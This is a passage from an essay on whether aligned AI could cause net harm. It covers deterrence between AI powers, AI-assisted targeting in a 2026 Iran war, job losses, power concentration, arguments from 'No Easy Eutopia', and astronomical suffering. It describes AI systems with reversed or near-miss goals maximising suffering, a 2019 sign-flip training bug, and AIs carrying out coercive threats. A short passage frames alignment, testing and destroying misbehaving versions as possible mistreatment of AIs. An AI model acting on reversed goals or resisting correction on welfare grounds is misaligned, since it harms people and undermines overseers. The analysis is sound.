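Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are problems with racing to build superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to sabotage one another with or without MAIM. Inspections, regular talks and agreed steps of escalation would at least make the temptation less dangerous. They also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and the threat still seems to deter such attacks. This is a fair defence of MAIM, but it assumes that the incentive to attack is there from the start, which makes the transition itself look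 more dangerous.

Mazarr questions that assumption. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than others, so that no single moment gives one country absolute superiority. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and protect their own by hiding, dispersing and strengthening them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach, inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

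Mazarr wants to protect data centres so that nobody gains by attacking first, while supporters of MAIM want to leave them exposed because heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if states rely on MAIM and AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Which policy is safer depends mostly on how quickly a lead could become decisive. Mazarr's is better if that takes many years, but it would reassure nobody if a lead could become decisive in three months. He concedes that what governments believe about this matters at least as much as the truth.

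### AI targeting in the Iran war

Armed forces have already used AI to fight much faster. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

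People disagree about the cause. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026).

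Each explanation has different implications for the case against aligned AI. If the intelligence was out of date, the system may have done exactly what its operators asked, but with bad information. If officers ignored warnings, most of the fault is theirs. Over-reliance would be the most worrying explanation, because it could recur in any army that tries to keep pace with a faster enemy. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, but many teams can check targets at once, so people could still have checked them carefully. To show that the AI did net harm, we would also need to know how many civilians a slower campaign would have killed.

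### Change that comes too fast

Even without a new weapon or a war, AI could do a lot of damage by changing ordinary life too quickly. Job losses are the clearest case. Suppose AI replaces 20% of a country's jobs, and 2.5% of workers retire each year. If the change took 20 years, half the workforce would retire in that time, so employers could cut the jobs without dismissing anyone, though young people would find fewer openings. If it took two years, only 5% would retire, and employers would have to dismiss another 15%. The economy might eventually create new jobs for them, but few welfare systems could support so many people at once. The overall unemployment rate might also give little warning, because companies can stop hiring well before they start dismissing people.

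The Windows on Theory essay speculates that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures rather than a single catastrophe. The First World War shows how a disaster can grow beyond what anyone intended, since no country that entered it planned to fight for four years. In one scenario, voters blame AI for heavy job losses, fairly or not, and opposition slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and keeps new models for its own security work and for the laboratories' research. China starts a secret programme of its own, and each country hears rumours about what the other has built. Finally, one of them believes it has a temporary lead and attacks.

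Any particular sequence this long is unlikely, and this one is meant only as a rough example of many. It still shows how job losses could contribute to a war even if most people found work again within a few years. Voters would have to believe AI caused the losses, but that belief could be wrong.

The author thinks AI will more likely than not be very good for people. If most voters were suffering, a democratic government would have to help them, and faster growth would give it the money. That is plausible for a rich democracy with a few years to prepare, but governments don't always act in time. They responded to COVID-19 within weeks but have failed for decades to deal with climate change. Laws passed in a panic also tend to be worse than laws planned in advance.

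Damage of this kind could outweigh AI's benefits without any dramatic disaster. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the value of AI is its benefits minus the costs of accidents, misuse and social disruption. If AI raised a country's income by £100 billion a year but cyberattacks, strikes and emergency benefits cost it £110 billion, the country would be worse off even if every system worked as its owner intended.

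### Tighter control or wider access?

To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, a government could reserve the strongest models for itself and a few trusted companies, restrict the publication of research and ban open models. The Windows on Theory essay explains that such measures reduce misuse but make it easier for a few people to take power, because they have far better AI than everyone else. Giving everyone powerful AI, and making governments and laboratories disclose how they use theirs, makes it harder to seize power but also gives powerful AI to terrorists and cultists.

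Bostrom argues from his hypothesis that civilisation would need to watch everybody in real time to be safe from every technology that might let individuals kill millions, and that this surveillance might have to start before anyone had invented such a technology. He also suggests milder measures against particular threats. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a machine for making it. Measures like this would leave most people's lives unchanged, but they only work against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

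The essay argues for narrow restrictions of this sort and otherwise wide access. AI monitors could look for signs of serious misuse without any human reading people's conversations. A North Korean officer who risks only a refusal loses little by trying an American model, but he will hesitate if trying it could expose his whole plan. Courts, legislators and journalists should have strong AI too, so they can keep watch on the government.

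A weaker argument the author makes for wide access is that if a model is reliable enough to use for national security or to train its successor, its developer should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. But a reliable model can still be misused. A model that obeys perfectly may be safe when a careful laboratory uses it but lethal when a group like Aum Shinrikyo does. Monitoring also works only while the developer runs the model, because nobody can see what people ask a model they have downloaded.

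Which policy is better depends partly on how bad each outcome would be. In the invented example below, tight control cuts the chance of a disaster but triples the chance of a lasting dictatorship, which would mean a loss of 100 points of value.

| | Wide access | Tight control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of lasting dictatorship | 2% | 6% |
| Expected loss if the world recovers from the disaster (a loss of 5) | 2.5 | 6.15 |
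| Expected loss if it never recovers (a loss of 100) | 12 | 9 |

Wide access is better than tight control if the world would recover from the disaster, but worse if it wouldn't. The two policies are equally good when the disaster causes a loss of about 57 points. So two people could agree on every probability in the table but recommend opposite policies because they disagree about whether the world would recover.

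### When does a disaster become permanent?

A consequentialist who counts all future people equally will care far more about permanent harm than temporary harm. Suppose civilisation will last a million equally good years, except that a disaster makes 50 of them worthless before the world fully recovers. The disaster would destroy 0.005% of the future's value. A one-in-10,000 chance of permanently losing half of that value would be just as bad. If the disaster also had a 1% chance of leading to such a permanent loss, that chance would matter 100 times as much as the 50 lost years.

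A disaster just bad enough to meet Bostrom's threshold would kill about 1.2 billion people. If each lost 40 years, that would be 48 billion years of life. For someone who cares only about people alive today, nothing that later generations built would make up for that loss.

Few disasters would be permanent by themselves. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) emphasise that evidence for one step towards extinction is not evidence for the next. To show that a pandemic or a war would end humanity, one has to explain why nobody would stop it from spreading, why people in remote places would die too, and why any survivors could not rebuild. They also count a collapse as recoverable even if the next civilisation has quite different institutions and technology.

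Survivors might rebuild and then face the same danger again. In Bostrom's story of the easy atomic bomb, people remember how to make the bomb or rediscover it as soon as they can make glass and electricity. If they never find a defence, the world stays vulnerable permanently. With a 1% chance of devastation each year, it would have about a 37% chance of avoiding devastation for a century, and less than a 1% chance of avoiding it for five centuries.

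A disaster could also have permanent political effects, even if people repaired the physical damage. The winner of a war over AI might have no rivals left who could stop it from ruling indefinitely. Or a government might respond to an engineered pandemic by having AI read everyone's messages. Voters might gladly accept this at first, but once the danger had passed, they would have to persuade the government to give up this power while it was still reading their messages.

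## Could a rich and peaceful future still lose most of its value?

The Forethought paper *No Easy Eutopia* argues that a future most of us would call a success could still be worth only a small fraction of what people could have achieved. In such a future, people get through the transition to advanced AI without a war or a plague, nobody seizes power, and aligned AI makes everyone rich. The paper values whole futures by comparing them with gambles.

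A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. If a future is not even mostly great, then a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. This is a startling claim to make about a happy world, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it did not seem obvious to them.

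### What could be wrong with utopia

Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion extremely happy people live on Earth, or beyond it if they choose. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they settle disputes by bargaining rather than war. Science advances safely, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

This world may have far too few people. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a single solar system of them. Nobody in the smaller world would notice the loss, because the people who missed out would never have existed. But choosing a larger population is also risky. With fixed resources, the total view might favour vast numbers of people who are each only moderately well off, and a view that also gives weight to average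 wellbeing might rank that world well below a smaller, happier one.

People could also be wrong about wellbeing. Some philosophers think it consists of pleasant experiences, others of getting what you want, and others of a list of goods that includes knowledge and friendship. The disagreement rarely matters today, because a doctor who cures a painful disease helps the patient on all three accounts. It would matter much more to a civilisation that could design minds. It might fill space with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody. That future could be close to ideal if pleasure is all that matters, but otherwise it would lack nearly everything of value.

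Somebody also has to decide who gets the resources of space. If they go to whoever arrives first, a few people may own almost everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share, much may go to people who waste it. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left as a nature reserve, which others would consider a waste. The first wave of settlement could claim nearly all the resources people can ever reach, so a mistake in dividing them might be permanent.

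A contented society could make any of these mistakes. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that kept slaves, subjugated women or punished criminals brutally, and often even the victims did not think these practices were wrong. Today, opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care about animals point to the tens of billions living in misery on farms. These critics can't all be right about everything, but it is hard to find a moral outlook on which today's world has no serious flaw.

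### Why one flaw might be enough

A serious flaw need not cost most of a future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it might if value is a product of several factors rather than a sum. Suppose there are seven independent factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety and the treatment of digital minds, and that the best feasible future scores 1 on each. A society that scores 0.9 on all seven has a value of

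0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48,

which is already short of mostly great, though no single score looks bad. One low score does far more damage. In an example from Forethought's notes to the paper, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. A person's life can be like this too, when everything is going well except for severe depression.

Another example in the paper has five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as that one.

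These figures depend heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to get population ethics right would probably do better on wellbeing too, especially if the same AI systems advised it on both. In the discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), Moorhouse pointed out that correlation between the factors can greatly raise the expected value of the future even if each factor's average stays the same. If the five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth 1/6, more than five times as much as if they were independent.

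The model assumes that the components of value multiply. A happy, free society in which everyone is much the same has lost something, but many people would deny that it has lost nearly everything. The model shows how a mostly good future could still score badly, but it doesn't show that value works this way.

### Are most moral views this demanding?

In its more systematic argument, the paper divides moral views into "fussy" ones, on which few futures are nearly as good as the best one, and "easygoing" ones, on which many are.

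On views that put no limit on how much value there can be, most of the possible value is hard to achieve. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. To achieve most of the possible value, a society would also have to use its resources in very nearly the best way, because some experiences may be vastly better than others. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds nobody has built yet, but it suggests that the best uses of resources could be far better than merely good ones.

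If value has an upper limit and a common-sense utopia already gets most of the way there, the other galaxies hardly matter, unless the limit applies to the universe as a whole. The universe probably contains a huge number of other civilisations, so humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice each extra galaxy would add about as much value as the last.

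The limit could instead apply only to what humanity adds. The result then depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose one flourishing solar system gets halfway to an upper limit of 1, one miserable solar system gets halfway to a lower limit of −1, and we add the two scores. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars, with misery at one of them, would score almost 1 for the good and −0.5 for the bad. Its total would be just under 0.5, which falls just short of mostly great.

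If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, one bad star makes no difference, and the view is easygoing. But strangely, a future with a million galaxies of misery, balanced exactly by happiness elsewhere, would be worth 0, and adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. Such views also tend to favour human extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

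A reader, OscarD, suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly, which avoids the sudden jump. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed the simplest version of this, and that it too would probably imply that near-term extinction would be very good.

Like easygoing views, fussy ones have awkward implications. On a view with no limit on value, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that absurd has as much reason to reject the unlimited view as Moorhouse and MacAskill have to reject the easygoing one. MacAskill has since developed another option in *The Saturation View*, a paper Forethought published in April 2026. On this view, extra copies of the same kind of life add less and less value, according to the Cosmos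 Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, which criticises it. Filling the universe with one ideal arrangement would then be a poor use of it. The list of plausible views is evidently still growing, so it is risky to conclude much from how many of the current ones are fussy.

### Would people agree on the right values?

People often hit narrow targets by aiming for them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers whether people might reach a mostly-great future in the same way. This could happen if most people came to hold the right values and acted on them, or if a minority did and traded with everyone else.

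The hope for agreement is common. MacAskill was surprised by how many people thought that even a world dictator would probably bring about a near-best future, because the dictator would eventually work out what was good and want to do it. AI could help people reflect, perhaps by running billions of simulations of each person thinking for millions of years from different starting points. The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* argues that, with AI doing the intellectual work, humanity's reflection on its values would not take very long.

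MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that it would bring people together. Two people who start in the same place and walk in slightly different directions will still be close after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People today agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. They also face pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation that the church should end the practice.

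Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. Women and enslaved people helped to change other people's minds by protesting and organising. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do that, and a company could train digital minds never to complain. OscarD was more hopeful in the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025). He suggested that most people just follow the ethics of polite society, but the few who sincerely look for the truth may slowly influence the rest. Moorhouse replied that the most persuasive ideas might not be the correct ones, even among people who reason very well.

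People might also ignore the advice. Politicians generally choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it, not ones who will tell them their values are wrong. Obedient AI would make this easy, because it would accept whatever starting assumptions its owner gave it. Even someone who sincerely wanted to be good might be unmoved by the conclusions of their wiser self, much as a Sumerian priest would be baffled by an argument for online privacy. Stefan Torges wrote for Forethought in November 2026 that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming".

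Greater wealth may not lead people to spend a much larger share of it on others. Billionaires own about $16 trillion between them and give away around $50 billion a year, which is only about 6% of their income if their wealth earns 5%. People might give more if they ran out of things to buy for themselves, but even someone with a galaxy to spare might use it for a million copies of himself.

If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people don't want to act on them, or would rather not learn them. If there aren't any, it is hard to see why people who start with different intuitions would come to agree. Even two utilitarians who want only to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was best, and on what sort of mind should have it.

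Building the right values into AI would not avoid the problem, because someone has to choose them. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) concludes that none of three leading methods gives an AI enough justification or political legitimacy to take sides where people reasonably disagree. The methods are collecting many people's opinions, training on human ratings, and giving AI a written constitution.

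### Could they trade instead?

People who disagree about values can still make deals, a practice known as moral trade. Suppose environmentalists want to preserve nature on Earth and total utilitarians want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could take the Earth and the utilitarians could take the distant galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. AI could find such bargains easily and perhaps make the contracts unbreakable. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this the most likely way to get close to eutopia.

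Trade works much less well if both sides want as many galaxies as possible. They might find a use of resources that satisfies both, such as a society of people who are blissful and wise. But even in the best case, each side would get the full value of two shares, so trade could at most double what it had.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of trade that could achieve far more. Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each of them values a galaxy full of copies of himself at 1,000, a galaxy of flourishing civilisations at 1, and copies of anyone else at nothing. Without a deal, everyone makes copies and gets 1,000. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets 1,000,000. But anyone who secretly cheats gets 1,000,999, which is 999,999 from the others' galaxies plus 1,000 from his own copies. Governments deal with this problem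 today by taxing everyone, and Forethought found it surprisingly hard to think of a voluntary method that would work. The deal also requires a lot of people, because with fewer than 1,000 owners, they are all better off making copies.

Trade can promote the right values only if somebody with power holds them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* includes a simple model of this. One person in 10,000 wants to fill the universe with the best kinds of life, one in 10,000 wants the same resources for something incompatible, and everyone else cares mainly about what happens nearby. The first two groups can therefore trade for the distant galaxies while giving up little in return, and they divide the galaxies according to each group's size. On average, the share of the possible value that the future achieves then depends on how many people hold power.

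| People who share power | Expected share of the possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

On these assumptions, rule by two dozen people would lose nearly all of the future's value even if they were no worse than average, because probably none of them would care about the right things. People who seize power are probably worse than average. But the rates are guesses, and the author's own estimates of the share of people who would end up with the right values range from one in four to one in a million. At one in four, even 25 people would probably include several. Sharing power among more people also raises the chance that one of them wants to destroy things, which is a danger if one person could do that alone.

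Threats are a further danger. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in, and the technology that makes promises unbreakable could make her threat more believable. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out a small number of such threats would be enough to cancel most of the good in the future. Forethought says there is little public research on the subject, partly because writing about threats might encourage them.

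MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Working through these arguments about agreement and trade made him more optimistic, and he now estimates 5–10%, leaving aside the risk of vast suffering. This estimate is a personal judgement, and nobody has data that could test it.

### Is falling short a harm?

Many people would reject such a demanding standard. An easygoing liberal might say that a common-sense utopia is about as good as a future can get, because what matters is that people live as they wish. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they intuitively strongly prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few centuries. They think this intuition is mistaken. People tend to imagine that one more improvement would make life nearly perfect, but once they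 have it, they want something else.

That may explain why the inhabitants of utopia would still see room for improvement, but it doesn't show that they have lost most of what matters. A liberal could accept every flaw on the list and still deny that any of them removes half the future's value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse allowed that some easygoing positions are "not totally doomed". One is the view of someone who needs only her own part of the universe to go well, provided that nothing morally repugnant happens in the rest. Another commenter asked why anyone should aim for a distant island they will probably miss, when they could improve the ship and reach better waters.

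Accepting the high standard doesn't imply that aligned AI does harm, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. The views on which a rich future falls furthest short are also those on which a world without advanced AI does worst. If value has no limit, a civilisation that never leaves the solar system is worth almost nothing, however pleasant it is, and a future with AI that achieved 5% of what was possible would be enormously better. On an easygoing view, aligned AI that brought about a common-sense utopia would also be a great improvement on the present.

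Aligned AI could do net harm if people would otherwise have settled space eventually, but more slowly and after more thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slower future would achieve 8% of the possible value and the rapid one 5%, with equal chances of survival. AI would then have done net harm, although everyone alive might be delighted with it. It could lead people to divide up the galaxies before they had thought about who should have them, or leave so few people in power that nobody with the right values could trade. The argument gives more reason to worry about haste and concentrated power, but it doesn't show that AI makes these mistakes more likely than the alternative would.

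Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, made a related objection in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*. He argued that if the future's value depends on getting a great many things right, people will get some of them wrong and the future will be nearly worthless whatever anyone does. There is much more to lose if wealth, better reasoning and bargaining would reliably lead people to a good outcome, but a "nasty whimsical permanent dictatorship" prevents it. MacAskill replied that value might depend on about five factors rather than a hundred, in which case correcting one or two could still make a large difference. On either view, AI does the most harm if it ruins a future that was otherwise likely to go well.

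The multiplication model also leaves out futures with negative value. In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, James Brobin objects that factors between 0 and 1 can never multiply to less than zero, yet a future in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe or punish wrongdoers without mercy could be worse than extinction. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse agreed that the essays do not discuss negative futures, but said this was to keep the argument focused, not because such futures were very unlikely.

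## Could aligned AI cause more suffering than it prevents?

A future can also be worse than nothing if it contains enough suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the usual definition of s-risks, which are events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) explains that "significant" means relative to the suffering people should expect in the future anyway. A galaxy of happy people who occasionally had headaches would not count, but a mostly happy civilisation still could. If one in a million of its 10³⁰ minds were in agony, that would be 10²⁴ minds.

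### Why indifference might be safer

Some people who expect misaligned AI to kill everyone still think that aligned AI would be worse. Their argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A misaligned superintelligence would be indifferent to people. It would kill them because it had other uses for their atoms.
2. An aligned one would take an interest in people, because its controllers do, and it could keep them alive.
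3. Almost anyone who might control it wants some group to suffer, or would tolerate that group's suffering.
4. Technology would remove the natural limits on suffering. A victim's body eventually gives out, but a mind running on a computer need not die or get used to pain, and its owner could make trillions of copies.
5. Lock-in could make this last until the stars burn out.
6. Suffering on that scale is worse than extinction.
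7. So aligned AI would probably be worse than misaligned AI.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which combines two very different claims. Wanting an enemy to suffer is much less common than not thinking about where one's food came from.

One reply is that very few people have ever become torturers, and that much of the cruelty in history came from fear or social pressure. If an AI acted on what its controllers would want after careful reflection, their hatreds might disappear. Defenders of the argument answer that slave owners who abused their slaves were often just selfish, and that most other people didn't care enough to stop them. They also doubt that anyone has "real" values underneath the influence of other people. In any case, an obedient AI would not wait for its owner to reflect.

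Other critics reject premise 6 because they don't think extreme suffering is worse than extinction. They can accept the rest of the argument and still want aligned AI.

### Cruelty

*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* raises concerns about ordinary people as well as sadists. The essay's title means that spreading an accurate understanding of AI risk could itself lead to astronomical suffering. Some religious states would think it just for billions of people to suffer eternally in hell. Even people with decent values have rarely thought about what should happen to the whole universe, and might give a terrible answer if they had to decide quickly.

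Sadists are rarer but may be more likely to gain power. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* notes that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). People who enjoy cruelty may therefore be unusually keen to gain power and good at gaining it. If, for illustration, one person in 100 were seriously sadistic, and such people were ten times as likely as anyone else to become sole ruler, the chance of a sadistic ruler would be about 9%.

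Sharing power would help only if the people who shared it could restrain one another. If 1,000 ordinary people each owned some galaxies and could do whatever they liked there, about ten of them would be sadists. None of the ten could hurt everyone, but stopping them from creating their own victims would require a law that applied everywhere and someone able to enforce it.

The wish to punish is far more common than sadism. Many people believe that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. As an essay on near misses on s-risk researcher Brian Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, points out, many Christians and Muslims have regarded eternal torture as part of divine justice. But most believers leave that punishment to God, and believing in hell is very different from wanting to create one. According to the essay, traditional religious belief will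 probably also keep declining as the world becomes more educated, and basic human instincts will probably prevent the very worst outcomes.

### Indifference to animals

Most of the suffering people cause today is a by-product of pursuing something else they want. Farmers keep chickens in crowded sheds to produce food, for example, not because they hate them. According to DiGiovanni, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. Forethought thinks the suffering on farms may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. If so, the technology that made people rich may not have made the world better overall.

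This is the best evidence that aligned AI could do the same. If a company told an obedient AI to produce chicken more cheaply, the AI might find ways to keep more birds in less space. It would be doing what its owner and most of the owner's customers had asked for. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue that aligning AI with society's present values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment" and could make society's blind spots permanent. Their examples include AI that expands factory farming and AI that neglects suffering while pursuing some other measure of success.

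AI could also make animal farming pointless by helping people develop cell-cultured or plant-based meat that is cheaper and tastes as good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think it more likely than not that animal farming will substantially decrease or stop, for both moral and economic reasons. They admit that meat consumption per person has been rising for more than 50 years. Still, a cheap substitute could largely solve this problem even if people's morals didn't improve.

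Wild animals are harder to help. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are 100 million to 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. Many small animals have huge numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth, so their lives may contain more suffering than pleasure, if they can feel anything. People who love nature might use AI to spread it to other planets, which would also spread the suffering. Tomasik thinks this danger is smaller than it sounds, because making a planet habitable would probably take thousands of years, and a civilisation of digital minds wouldn't need habitable planets.

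### Indifference to digital minds

People might treat digital minds much as they treat farm animals. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes the possibility that people own them like any other software and can do whatever they want with them. Even if the minds did not suffer, their lives could be much worse than they might have been. Their owners might in effect kill enormous numbers of them by switching them off or changing them too much. It might also be wrong to own such a mind even if it enjoyed its life and wanted to do its work.

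DiGiovanni gives two reasons why a civilisation might create digital minds that suffer. It might need enormous numbers of them to do its computing. It might also run detailed simulations, for example to study how life evolves on other planets. Simulated animals could go through the same hunger and disease as real ones, and a scientist who wanted accurate results might have no reason to prevent this suffering.

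The answer depends heavily on how hard it would be to build minds that do the same work without suffering. If it were easy, owners who cared even slightly would prevent the suffering, because doing so would cost almost nothing. If it made each mind 20% more expensive, they might accept the suffering to save money, as meat producers do today. Forethought warns that biased training could also lead the owners' AI advisers to tell them that digital minds are mere tools.

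Research on AI welfare raises the possibility that alignment itself could be a form of mistreatment. If an AI has interests that matter morally, its developers may wrong it by deceiving it during tests, making it suffer during training, or destroying the versions that misbehave. Successful alignment might require a great deal of this treatment, but would not excuse it.

People could also give digital minds too much weight. Digital minds can multiply much faster than humans, so if each had a vote, they would soon outvote us. Forethought notes that the world could then lose almost everything of value if human values are especially important. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs.

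Nobody knows whether digital minds can feel anything. Some people argue that a conventional computer can never have a single, unified experience, however complicated its program. If they are right, the largest s-risks disappear, but so does much of the case for an astronomically good future, since most of the trillions of happy minds in it would be digital too. Doubt about digital consciousness therefore lowers both the expected suffering and the expected happiness, and doesn't by itself make the future look better or worse.

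### Conflict

Powerful agents might also cause suffering that none of them wants, through threats like Alice's to mistreat the animals Bob cares about. An agent may carry out a threat that has already failed, even though doing so uses resources and won't change the target's decision, because if it never carries out its threats, nobody will believe the next one. The target has a similar reason not to give in, since giving in once invites more threats. Each side may therefore commit to not backing down, hoping that the other will.

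Suppose a threat earns 10 units of resources if the target gives in, and costs 1 unit to carry out if it doesn't. Making threats is then profitable on average if targets give in more than one time in eleven. If they give in 20% of the time, the expected gain from each threat is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2,

although the agent has to carry out four threats in every five. It would prefer not to hurt anyone, but it profits from a policy that usually ends in suffering.

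Aligned AIs could still come into conflict, because serving an owner well may require making threats or refusing to give in to them. DiGiovanni expects the familiar causes of war between rational opponents to apply to AIs too. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore study how to design AI systems that reach agreements instead of fighting. Superhuman AI might be better than people at reaching agreements, particularly if each side could check what the other intended.

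Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly optimistic, because cooperation usually benefits everyone involved and a civilisation that has survived long enough to settle space has probably learnt to cooperate. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A civilisation could also survive because one side defeated all the others, and it might later meet a rival it could not defeat.

### Near misses

The remaining danger comes from AI whose goals almost match human values. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would be indifferent to whether anyone was happy or miserable, but one with slightly wrong goals for how minds should be treated might fill the universe with minds that suffer.

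Reducing Suffering gives two simplified examples. In the first, called SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of what humans value, but a mistake reverses a plus or minus sign. The AI then does everything it can to bring about what people most want to avoid, and a more accurate description of their values makes the result worse. In the second, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but it misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. This would cause far less suffering per mind than SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

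Sign errors do happen. In 2019, OpenAI was training a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. The Reducing Suffering essay mentions a human case from Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. An aide meant to warn a colleague that an email from hackers was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The hackers got in, whereas a nonsensical reply would have done no harm.

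The essay uses a rough calculation to show why this matters so much to people who want to reduce suffering. Suppose the future will, by default, contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that removed all of it would reduce suffering by a millionth of the maximum, while an AI whose goal was reversed, so that it maximised suffering, would cause nearly the maximum. So if the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, giving the AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good on average. Reversing a concern for happiness would do little damage by comparison, because the future would also contain very little of the happiness it could, leaving the AI little to destroy.

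Tomasik treats this calculation as inconclusive. An AI with slightly wrong values might still avoid causing the worst kinds of agony, whereas a paperclip-making AI would run painful simulations if they were useful. The near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create fewer minds that can feel anything.

*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* gives a reason to think such accidents are extremely unlikely. Describing a hell to an AI takes about as much information as describing a utopia. Developers who can't describe a utopia will therefore probably miss both by a long way, and those who can will probably get the utopia if they want it. This is a good reply to the idea that small inaccuracies would gradually turn a utopia into a hell. It is less convincing against SignFlip, where the developers provide nearly all the right information and make only one mistake.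 But tests and independent checks should catch a reversed sign.

Most near misses involve misaligned AI, because the system doesn't do what its controllers intend. They are therefore a risk of narrowly failing to align AI rather than of succeeding. But an aligned AI could produce something like the second example if its controllers had a mistaken idea of happiness and it created the minds they asked for.

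### What aligned AI could prevent

But aligned AI could also end a great deal of existing suffering. Millions of children die every year from diseases that are easy to prevent. AI could help develop vaccines, treatments for chronic pain and depression, and cheap alternatives to meat, and it could make the poorest countries much richer. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* accepts that AI could substantially reduce suffering as well as increase it. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that superintelligence could help prevent s-risks as well as cause them.

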